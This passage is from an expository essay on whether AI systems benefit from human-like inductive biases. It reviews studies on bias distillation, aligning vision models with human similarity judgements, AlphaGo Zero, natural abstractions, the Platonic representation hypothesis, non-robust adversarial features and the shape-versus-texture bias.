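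But a learner with no such expectation could produce the same result. Suppose it starts out treating every chance of heads as equally likely and always reports the most probable value, which is the proportion of heads it has seen. Once a chain produces ten heads in a row, the learner reports 1 and the chain is stuck there, because all later tosses come up heads. Starting from a fair coin, about three chains in five would be stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 rounds.

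Zhu and Griffiths separately tested the recovered prior on the causal task by collecting new causal judgments from GPT-4 and predicting them with Bayesian models that used different priors. For causes that prevent an effect, predictions from the recovered prior had a correlation of 0.79 with GPT-4's judgments, against 0.72 for a uniform prior, but the recovered prior's typical error was slightly larger. For causes that produce an effect, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.85. This is some evidence that the method recovered a real prior, though the recovered prior's advantage over a uniform one is small.

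### Teaching a network to start with a chosen bias

A researcher can try to give a neural network a chosen prior by setting its starting weights. In meta-learning, a program finds good starting weights by training on many related tasks.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used this to build what they call inductive bias distillation. The method has three steps:

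1. Write the desired bias as a prior over tasks.
2. Draw many tasks at random from that prior.
3. Train a copy of the network on each task, test the copy on new examples, and adjust the original's starting weights so that its next copy will learn that task better.

Each task was to learn a small artificial language, such as the one containing the strings AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior gave higher probability to languages with short definitions in a fixed set of basic operations, such as joining two parts or repeating a part. After distillation, the researchers tested the network on 56 languages it had not practised on. To perform as well as the best symbolic learner, a Bayesian program, an ordinary network with the same architecture needed roughly ten times as many examples. The network with the distilled bias needed about as many examples as the Bayesian program, and it learned a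 language in at most two and a half minutes, while the program sometimes took a week.

They then trained both networks on 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a network predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the network is as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 20 equally likely words. The ordinary network scored 19.75 and the one with the distilled bias 19.67, a difference of less than half a per cent. With much smaller networks and one thirty-second of the text, the scores were 57.4 and 51.2, so the bias reduced perplexity by about 11 per cent.

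The network with the distilled bias also handled sentences that repeat a structure several times better, as in "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Repetition was one of the basic operations in the prior. When the researchers removed the items about repetition from one set of grammatical tests, the two networks scored almost the same (73.3 per cent correct against 73.2).

So a strong bias helped most when data were scarce and the task had the structure the bias favoured. It is less clear that the bias was human. McCoy and Griffiths adapted the prior from a model by Yang and Piantadosi, who wrote in *One model for the learning of language* that they did not intend to build in the specific biases experiments have found in real learners. Linguists designed operations such as repetition with human languages in mind. But the experiment would have run the same way with a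 prior that no human shares, and that prior would also have helped on languages drawn from it.

In 2022 Sreejan Kumar and colleagues used a relative of iterated learning to collect small grids of coloured tiles that fit human expectations. They also made control grids that had similar simple statistics but lacked the human patterns. The task was to uncover all the tiles of one colour while uncovering as few others as possible. People did better on the grids that fit human expectations than on the controls, but agents trained by ordinary meta-learning did not.

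The researchers then trained the agents to predict people's descriptions of the grids as well as to play. This made the agents' performance more like people's. Descriptions generated from a template helped less. Training on short programs that reproduced the grids also worked, provided that the programs could define and reuse new building blocks. People rarely wrote those building blocks, so the useful ingredient may have been abstraction, which human language also supplies. The grids on which the agents improved also came from people's prior, so any learner that acquired that prior should have done well on them.

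### Adjusting a vision model's sense of similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, made the largest attempt so far to change representational alignment directly. Vision networks often group things by appearance. One network in the study placed pictures of lizards closer to pictures of some plants and fruits than people would, because of shared textures, colours or backgrounds. It was good at telling similar breeds of dog apart, but its representations barely reflected that a dog and a fish are both animals.

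The team began with an existing collection of 4.7 million human judgments about 1,854 objects, each made by a person who saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large vision model to make the same choices, and it matched people 61.7 per cent of the time. Guessing would match them a third of the time, and the best possible score was about 67 per cent because people often disagree with each other. The researchers then used the adjusted model to choose the odd one out in ten million new sets of three photographs, and trained several other vision models to reproduce its choices.

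The students' judgements became much more like people's. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of human participants 36 to 57 per cent of the time, while the students agreed 66 to 69 per cent of the time. That is more often than the participants agreed with one another, which is possible because the students were compared with the majority, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The students were also more uncertain about the sets that people took longer to judge.

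The models also got better at other tasks. The team gave each model one labelled picture per category and asked it to classify the rest, using ten image collections ranging from flowers to satellite photographs of land use. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model's accuracy on a collection of pet images rose 2.7-fold. On photographs that people recognise but vision models tend to get wrong, the models improved by up to 9.5 percentage points.

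These practical gains count against the idea that making a machine more human-like always sacrifices performance. But people drew up the categories in all of these tests. In one, a model trained on some members of a broad category has to recognise others, such as breeds of dog it hasn't seen. A model that has already been taught how people sort animals and objects into broad groups has learned part of what this test measures. To support the evidential claim, the same training would have to help with facts that don't depend on how people classify things, such as which of two unfamiliar plants is poisonous.

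The students learned from a powerful teacher model as well as from people. The teacher had learned a great deal about photographs before anyone adjusted it, and training on its judgments could have passed on some of that knowledge. Comparing these students with the original ones therefore combines the effect of that knowledge with the effect of the human judgments. Measuring what the human judgments added requires a comparison with students that learned from the same teacher before the adjustment.

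### Why a U-shaped relation cuts both ways

In the earlier study *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared existing models instead of changing them. They measured how closely 491 vision models matched more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, and how well each model learned new categories from a few examples. They expected the models that matched the human judgments most and least closely to learn best.

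Their argument treats teaching as communication over a noisy line. Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. Alice tells him where it belongs by answering questions such as "Is it more like a robin than an eagle?" If Bob's sense of similarity differs from hers, some of her answers will be wrong from his point of view. Let ε be the fraction that are wrong. The amount of useful information in each answer, in bits, is then

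C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

When Bob agrees with Alice about everything, ε is 0 and each of her answers gives him one bit. When ε is 0.1, each answer gives him about 0.53 bits, so he needs nearly twice as many answers. When ε is 0.3, he needs more than eight times as many as when ε is 0, and when it is 0.5, the answers give him no information. When ε is 0.9, Bob can reverse everything Alice tells him and be right nine times out of ten, so each answer again gives him about 0.53 bits, which is more than he gets when he agrees with her only moderately often.

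The results followed the predicted pattern. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on three difficult sets of images for the five models most aligned with people, the five closest to average alignment and the five least aligned. Alignment here means the correlation between a model's similarity scores and people's.

| Images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
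| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

Highly aligned models did best, as we would expect if human biases help machines learn. But the least aligned models beat those with average alignment, so making a very unhuman model slightly more human-like might make it worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that close alignment is often enough for good performance but isn't necessary, and that people who can't achieve it may do better not to try.

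However, the theory may not explain the right-hand column. It predicts that models learn worst when they agree with people on half of all comparisons, and that they improve again only as agreement falls below half. The experimenters tested for a U shape around the average alignment of their 491 models. The average model probably agrees with people on more than half of comparisons, so a model could be well below average and still agree with people on most of them. Its good performance would then need another explanation. Architecture is an obvious candidate, because all the models from one family, BEiT, had very low alignment and learned well from few examples.

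Alignment also tended to accompany other advantages. Models trained on a larger image collection or on another model's outputs tended to be both more human-like and better at learning from few examples. After the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy on a standard test, alignment could account for about 20 per cent of the variation in how well models learned from a single example. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the pictures used to measure alignment. For problems such as protein folding, the researchers recommend aligning a model with the relevant physical laws instead of with people.

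Some of the benefit may not require human brains. *Monkey upload* describes work that aligns vision networks with brain recordings from macaque monkeys. Earlier studies of this kind used recordings from the first area of the visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges, and mostly reported better performance and greater resistance to distorted or deceptive images. Macaques share much of our visual system but not our concepts, so these networks didn't gain a specifically human way of classifying the world. The improvement could come from something both species inherited because it suits natural scenes.

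### What people lose when a game looks wrong

Researchers can also remove the conditions that human biases fit and measure how much worse people do. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a simple game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Players received no instructions. The researchers then changed how the game looked but not its rules or shortest route, and 120 new players tried each version.

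| What the version hid or changed | Average time to finish, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| What each object is | 4.3 |
| Which surfaces one can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects carry misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 |
| Which surfaces one can stand on or climb, and which work alike | 7.6 |
| What each object is, and which things are objects | 7.7 |
| All of these visual clues | 20 |

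In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and many gave up. The researchers had to raise the payment to keep people playing. Specific expectations about keys and ladders mattered less than general ones, such as the expectation that distinct objects are worth investigating or that things that look alike behave alike.

The team also tested a learning algorithm that explores whatever it can't yet predict, using a simpler game because the full one was too hard for algorithms of that time. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces the figure could stand on made no significant difference. The algorithm took nearly twice as long only when surfaces that worked alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a similar expectation built in, that things that look alike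 work alike.

With meaningless pictures, people still learned a small trial game about 600 times faster than the algorithm. They needed about 6,500 actions, or 3,000 when the pictures made sense, while the algorithm needed about four million in both cases. The algorithm was therefore not better off without human expectations. People learned faster partly because they still had other useful expectations, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a figure left.

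But human designers make video games for human players. They put a key near a locked door because they know what players will try. The results are therefore excellent evidence that human biases help in worlds that people have designed, but weaker evidence about whether they help elsewhere in nature. In another game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in plain view and hid several rewards in empty space. The 30 people who played it went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

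### AlphaGo Zero and the bitter lesson

The best-known evidence against building in human knowledge comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A year later DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which received the rules but no human games. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

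For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on games by human experts. This network was better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. In Go, then, the network that more closely matched human experts was the weaker player. AlphaGo Zero also learned skills in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, a way of chasing stones across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

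Go is an unusually favourable case for learning without human help, because a computer can generate as many new games as it needs, with perfect rules and an undisputed winner each time. AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games, which would take a person playing ten a day more than 1,300 years. It also had built-in biases, including convolutional filters and the assumption that a rotated or reflected position has the same value, but these came from the geometry of the board rather than from how people think about it.

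Self-play can also leave gaps that human players don't have. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo, a later superhuman Go program that also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by getting KataGo to make serious mistakes, mostly over groups of stones that form a ring. It otherwise played poorly, and human players learned to copy its method. A program can surpass people without copying them, as AlphaGo Zero did, but beating normal opponents doesn't guarantee that it generalises well everywhere.

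Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from rewards, drew a general moral in a short essay of 2019 called "The Bitter Lesson". He described a pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, and it improves.
2. The improvement levels off, because the program can make little use of additional computing power.
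3. Computing becomes cheaper, and general methods of search and learning overtake the program.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied that the successful systems contain plenty of human design, such as the convolutional network. Sutton had already acknowledged in his essay that convolution was one of the few assumptions modern vision systems kept. In 2020 a team at Google showed that even this assumption could become unnecessary. They tested vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and have to learn most of the relations between them. When trained on about 1.3 million images, these networks were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, but with 300 million images they were at least as accurate.

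This agrees with the results on distilled biases, which made a large difference when there was little text to learn from and almost none when there was a lot. It also fits the bound on a Bayesian learner's regret, which implies that a poor prior matters less as the learner makes more predictions. Sutton's lesson is therefore strongest when data are abundant and cover the cases a system will meet, and it is much less useful for the robot in its first hour in a new kitchen.

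### Does scale replace human biases or produce them?

Large models trained on human data complicate Sutton's contrast between human knowledge and general learning. GPT-4 learned human expectations about lifespans from text, because people's writing contains both facts about how long people live and evidence of what they expect. A general method applied to enough human data may therefore produce human-like biases without anyone designing them.

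The evidence from vision is mixed. In 2022 some of the researchers who later worked on the odd-one-out teacher compared many vision networks. They found that size and architecture had almost no effect on how well a network matched human similarity judgments, while training data and task mattered much more. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected millions of odd-one-out choices from large models trained on text, or on text and images together. They used those choices to map 1,854 objects, which formed groups much like those in human judgments, although nobody had trained the models specifically to make such judgments.

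Muttenthaler and colleagues gave their odd-one-out test to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large Google models that handle both text and images. Both roughly matched or slightly beat the better ordinary vision models, but did clearly worse than the much smaller models that had learned from the human-adjusted teacher. Networks trained on photographs chosen to resemble what people see in daily life did badly. Training on an enormous amount of human material did not give the two Gemini models a fully human sense of similarity, though both are now well over a year old and newer models may have come closer.

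How human-like a network appears also depends on where researchers look inside it. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks with various architectures, sizes and training methods can match human judgments of shapes well. The match was closest in the final layer of the convolutional networks and in the middle layers of transformers trained on pictures with captions. A researcher who examined only the final layer of such a transformer could wrongly conclude that it lacks a human-like representation, because the later layers transform the one found in the middle.

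Scaling up training can therefore either replace human input or supply more of it, depending on the data. AlphaGo Zero could generate unlimited new games from the rules of Go, and it did better without human examples. Models trained on text and captioned photographs learn from material that people selected and described, so a larger training set usually contains more human judgments as well as more facts about the world.

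## Is it human-likeness or the structure of the world that does the work?

AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, yet during training it rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that Go players had worked out over centuries, before moving on to variations of its own. The most likely explanation is that these moves are strong under the rules of Go, so any learner that plays enough games will find them.

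The same explanation might cover every useful match between human and machine biases:

1. An inductive bias leads to true predictions when it fits the structure of the problem.
2. Human biases fit many everyday problems, because evolution and experience shaped them on such problems.
3. Training favours machine biases that fit the machine's problems.
4. When people and machines face similar problems, biases that fit those problems will tend to resemble each other.
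5. So the resemblance is a by-product, and what justifies both biases is their fit with the world.

Two thermometers in a room agree because both respond to the temperature of the air. It makes sense to check a new thermometer against an old one, but their agreement isn't what makes either reading correct. If human and model biases likewise agree because both reflect the structure of the world, then human-likeness can be evidence for a bias but can't be what justifies it. Learners with no access to human opinions should then often arrive at human categories, and two hypotheses from AI research develop that idea.

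### Wentworth's natural abstractions

In a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis. He defines an abstraction as a short summary of a system that keeps everything relevant to predicting things far away from it. For example, a metal gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, when balls bounce around in a closed box, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow with every collision until nobody can predict where any ball will be. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same, so an observer can still use them to make predictions later.

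The right summary depends on the gears and the balls, not on who is predicting them. Any learner with limited memory that has to predict the gearbox does well to store the angle, whether it runs on neurons or transistors. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems have such short summaries, a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same ones, and people use these same summaries in everyday thought and language. The third claim could fail even if the first two held, since machines might agree on abstractions that people miss.

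Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's concepts must translate into another's. As a simple illustration, suppose a coin toss decides whether two sealed envelopes will both contain red cards or both contain blue ones, and somebody writes a random number on each card. Alice explains the cards by their shared colour. Her concept meets two conditions:

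- Mediation: once she knows the colour, one card gives her no further information about the other.
- Redundancy: she can read the colour off either card alone.

Bob may explain the cards with a different concept, as long as it also accounts for everything the two cards have in common. The colour appears on both cards, so Bob's concept must include it, but it can also include other things, such as the number on the first card. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any concept meeting both conditions translates in this way, and that Alice has no such guarantee for any other kind of concept. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. Their physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, which an observer can find from any sizeable part of the gas.

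The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about what they will observe and agree on how to divide the observations into parts. It therefore doesn't apply if one person expects the next emerald to be green and the other expects it to be blue. The theorem may explain why learners who have reached the same predictions share concepts, but it doesn't explain why they had the inductive biases they needed to reach those predictions.

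A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raises another difficulty, which is that useful abstractions may not be unique. Several summaries of a system might all be good, as competing scientific schools suggest. A machine could then model the world well and still use concepts that people find foreign.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues make a similar claim about neural networks in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and similar inputs get similar lists. They propose that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same events, so a network that learns from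 either should end up with much the same model of those events.

The argument is easiest to follow in an idealised world where each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Some networks learn to tell inputs that occur close together from inputs that don't. Under suitable conditions, the similarity such a network assigns to two inputs a and b will approach, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

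Here P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b together. If dogs appear in 10 per cent of scenes and leads in 5 per cent, they would appear together by chance in 0.5 per cent. If they appear together in 2 per cent, the ratio is 4 and its base-2 logarithm is 2. Replacing every picture with its sentence leaves all these frequencies unchanged, so a network that learns from the sentences learns the same similarities.

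Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues mention that it is hard to put the experience of watching a total solar eclipse into words, or to photograph a belief in freedom of speech. They therefore measured how closely actual networks agree. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten other pairs that a vision model represented as most similar, and the ten that a language model did. The score is the fraction that appear on both lists, so two matches out of ten give 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

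Better language models matched vision models more closely, and among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. But the highest agreement between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues do not settle whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

### What the later tests found

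Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Representations that are longer lists of numbers produce more accidental similarity. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by accident. They estimated this accidental similarity by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and then corrected the scores for it.

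Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. When they measured agreement with CKA, which compares all the similarities in a collection at once, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When they measured agreement by the overlap of nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as neighbours, but not in how far apart they place them.

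Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that vision and language models agree in detail even on which items are nearest neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models, or between two language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

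As the collection grew, the overlap between vision and language models held steady only when the number of neighbours stayed at one per cent of the collection's size. The models therefore share broad categories, such as cars, but arrange the members of a category differently. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with greater similarity to vision models.

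The most recent paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the conflict to the measures. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among 15 million items than among 1,024, so the larger test requires agreement about finer distinctions, which partly explains the lower score. The paper also attributes the loss of the trend in CKA to how Gröger's team corrected for picking the best pair of layers. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, more capable language models still agreed more with vision models after correction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on a single overall arrangement.

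All sides accept some agreement on broad categories. This supports the idea that a network will separate cars from dogs whatever kind of data it learns from. It gives much less support to the idea that a network will share people's finer preferences, and an inductive bias is often needed to choose between similar alternatives, such as the exactly-one rule and the odd-number rule.

### The common-source problem

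Even the broad agreement might come from people rather than from the structure of the world. People selected and described the training material, so a vision model and a language model that both treat cars as a category may have learned to do so from how people photograph and describe cars.

The same problem affects one of Huh and colleagues' most striking examples. They found that arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs, or colour words by how often they occur together in text, gives a layout much like that of human colour perception. But a colour photograph normally records three numbers at each point because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. A camera made for bees, which see ultraviolet light, would produce different statistics from the same meadow.

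Machines can also resemble each other because they have similar designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones (CKA scores of 0.864 versus 0.612). Untrained networks have learned nothing about the world, so their similarity can't come from discovering its structure. Some of it may be the accidental similarity that Gröger and colleagues corrected for, but the result is still a reason not to treat a high score as evidence that models have discovered the same structure. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

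A small calculation shows how much copying matters. Suppose one of two rules about poisonous mushrooms is right. One goes by the gills and the other by the soil, and each starts with a probability of 50 per cent. A learner who studies mushrooms independently settles on the right rule 80 per cent of the time. People favour the gill rule, which raises its probability to 80 per cent. Then a machine favours it too. How much this adds depends on how often the machine simply copies people:

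| How often the machine copies people | Chance that it agrees if people are right | Chance that it agrees if people are wrong | Probability of the gill rule after it agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Half the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Bayes' rule gives the last column. Before the machine answers, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the gill rule. An independent machine is four times as likely to agree with people if they are right as if they are wrong, so its agreement raises the odds to 16 to 1. A machine that always copies people has a bias exactly as trustworthy as theirs. It would agree with them whether or not they were right, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many such machines agree.

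Now suppose the machine favours the soil rule. It can't have copied that from people, so it must have reached its answer independently. If it copies nine times in ten, the chance of disagreement is 0.02 when people are right and 0.08 when they are wrong. A disagreement therefore lowers the odds that people are right from 4 to 1 to even, just as it would if the machine never copied. So a genuine disagreement from a machine that learns mostly from people is as strong evidence as one from an independent expert, even though the machine's agreement is weak evidence.

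The calculation assumes that, without copying, the two learners' mistakes are independent. But if people and the machine both studied mushrooms from the same unusual wood, they might make the same mistake without either copying the other. Vision models trained on human odd-one-out judgments are a clear case of copying, so their agreement with people isn't independent evidence that people are right.

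Better evidence for shared structure comes from machines that learn without human descriptions. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues gave a small network simulated positions of the Sun and Mars in Earth's sky and trained it to predict later positions. The network could use only two stored numbers to make its predictions. After training, these numbers encoded the positions of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, as in Copernicus's system. The researchers had not given the network that description, but they had required the stored numbers to change at a steady rate, which favours a Sun-centred description.

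### Features that predict well and mean nothing to people

The strongest evidence against a general convergence on human categories comes from an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. It concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that people hardly notice but that make a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers had assumed that these changes exploit random flaws in a network. Ilyas's team suspected that they alter real clues, and tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

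1. Take a photograph, such as one of a dog, and alter it very slightly until a trained network classifies it as something else, such as a frog.
2. Label the altered picture "frog", although it still looks like a dog to everyone.
3. Do the same to the whole training set, with a fixed substitute for each class, so that every label looks wrong.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and labels alone.
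5. Test it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

A network that relied on what people see in the altered pictures would learn to call dogs frogs, and would get almost every test picture wrong. The network trained on those pictures got 43.7 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In another version, where each picture's substitute label was chosen at random, the network got 63.3 per cent right. Networks with normal training scored about 95 per cent. The networks trained on altered pictures could only have learned the correct classes from the faint patterns that the alterations had added, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what they show.

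Ilyas's team called such patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the picture can reverse them. Different networks tend to learn the same ones, which helps to explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools others. Networks can therefore resemble one another because they have learned useful patterns that people don't share. In the same year, Preetum Nakkiran showed that not all adversarial examples rely on non-robust features. He constructed some that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about ordinary pictures.

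A defender of natural abstractions can reply that these patterns are too fragile to count as natural abstractions. A dog's outline is still recognizable in fog, through a poor camera or in a bad print, but a faint pattern in the pixels might be lost, so a distant observer could learn very little from it. This seems true of many of the patterns. However, the test and training photographs came from the same collection, where the patterns were good predictors, so training a model only to predict the collection's labels would not teach it to ignore them.

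The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 what these features are. They might be real patterns in nature that human senses and brains can't detect, or artefacts of how a network or camera processes its input. Buckner compares artefacts to lens flare, the bright spots that appear in a photograph when sunlight scatters inside the camera. The spots aren't objects in the sky, but someone who understands how they form can use them to work out where the sun was.

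Artefacts can therefore be informative, and people's inability to see a feature doesn't determine whether to trust it. That depends on whether the process that produces the feature will continue in the cases where somebody wants to use it. If a hospital's scanner leaves a faint trace that happens to correlate with a disease, a network may diagnose patients well there and fail at another hospital. If the trace comes from diseased tissue, ignoring it because doctors can't see it could harm patients. Experiments with other scanners could distinguish these cases in a way that comparing the network with a doctor could not.

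### Texture, shape and what became of the difference

Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a simpler disagreement between people and networks in a study first released in 2018. They made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. When people chose either the category that matched the shape or the one that matched the texture, they chose shape about 96 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so only 22 per cent of the time.

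The researchers then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the objects. Trained on these images, the same kind of network chose shape 81 per cent of the time. It also coped better with many kinds of image distortion, which suggested that the human-like preference for shape had made it more reliable.

In 2021 Chaithanya Kumar Mummadi and colleagues trained networks in several ways that strengthened their preference for shape, and found that this preference didn't by itself protect them against distortions. The protection came from the varied styles in the training pictures, and the stronger preference for shape was a by-product. This is a small-scale example of the rival explanation, in which networks become more human-like and more reliable but the first change doesn't cause the second.

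The preference for texture also varies between neural networks. Katherine Hermann and colleagues showed in 2020 that it depends heavily on how researchers alter the training pictures. Random cropping strengthens it, while blurring or colour distortion weakens it. In 2023 a Google vision model with 22 billion weights chose shape in 87 per cent of conflicts between shape and texture. Another team's classifier, built from the image generator Imagen, did so in 99 per cent, slightly more often than people. Both models had learned from enormous collections of human photographs and descriptions, so the common-source problem applies to them too.

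Tom Burgert and colleagues questioned the original test in 2025 because it forces a choice between two cues instead of measuring how much a network needs each. They removed one kind of information at a time and found that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shapes. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture. We would expect these differences if training fits a bias to the problem, and they give little reason to impose the human preference for shape on every kind of image.

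### Applying the counterfactual test

History comes close to showing what would follow for the network that learned about Mars if human minds had been different. For well over a thousand years, most astronomers placed Earth at the centre of the universe. The network's description would have contradicted theirs, but it would have been just as good, because the planets moved then as they do now. Its agreement with astronomers today is evidence that both are right, but the description is justified by its fit to the planets' orbits.

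Cases where networks and people diverge don't all support the same answer. If somebody alters a photograph of a real dog until a network classifies it as a frog, the network is wrong about the animal that was photographed. People would be wrong about it too if they could see the faint patterns and found them more striking than the outline.

The cat with elephant skin is different because no such animal was photographed. A network that answers "elephant" is wrong only about what people would call the picture. If people had always recognised animals by their skin, "elephant" would have been the correct answer, and the networks that answered "cat" would have needed retraining.

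## Do shared biases make a system easier to instruct and check?

Even if machine biases are justified by their fit to the world, people might have a separate reason to want machines with human biases. People almost never spell out everything they want a machine to do. The woman with the blue mug needs a robot that groups crockery as she does, even if another grouping would be more accurate, so this reason doesn't depend on human biases being accurate.

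### Four examples and an unspoken rule

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* studies this kind of teaching with a number game. A computer program accepts only some of the numbers from 1 to 100. Players see a few accepted numbers, drawn at random, and rate how likely the program is to accept others.

After seeing only 16, the eight players were unsure about most numbers, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two close to 1 and all other test numbers close to 0. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they mostly accepted numbers within two or three of that range.

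Bayes' rule explains part of this. If a rule accepts n numbers, each random example has a probability of 1/n, and four examples together have a probability of (1/n)⁴. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers up to 100. The examples 2, 8, 16 and 64 therefore favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by

(50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800 to 1.

It would be a remarkable coincidence if a program that accepts every even number had produced four powers of two.

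But the same calculation favours some odd rules. "Powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so the calculation favours it over "powers of two" by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1. Leaving out 4 as well raises the ratio to about 5 to 1. These rules fit the examples better, but the players ignored them, so only the players' prior can have ruled them out. Tenenbaum built a similar prior into his model by limiting it to 5,083 hypotheses, all of them either familiar mathematical properties or runs of consecutive numbers. The model's predictions accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the players' ratings.

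A learner without such a prior would learn very little from the four examples. If it started with equal probabilities for every possible set of numbers, it would end up giving 32 and 33 the same probability, about 48 per cent. People can teach the rule with four numbers because they already agree about which rules are worth considering. A community whose members all found it natural to leave out 32 could teach "powers of two except 32" just as quickly.

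*Human-like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) proposes a way to give a machine a human-like prior. The learner states its hypotheses in ordinary language, even when the task doesn't involve language, which steers it towards generalisations that people find natural. Stating hypotheses in English can make a bad explanation too probable, such as witches causing fires, but the same human bias helps when a learner has to guess what a person means.

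### Machine teachers and human students

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, tested how much a shared sense of similarity matters in teaching. Each of their 480 human students saw a grid of either blank cells or dinosaur drawings and had to sort the items into categories. A machine teacher labeled one item from each category, choosing the items using its own copy of the grid, on which some items had changed places. An item in the middle of a category on the teacher's grid might therefore be a misleading example on the student's.

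Students generally did better when the two grids were more alike. A teacher that knew every category but had an alignment of 0.3 with the student got about the same results as one that had 40 per cent of the categories wrong but an alignment of 0.8. However, the researchers simulated the teachers' errors after the experiment, so no student learned from an inaccurate teacher.

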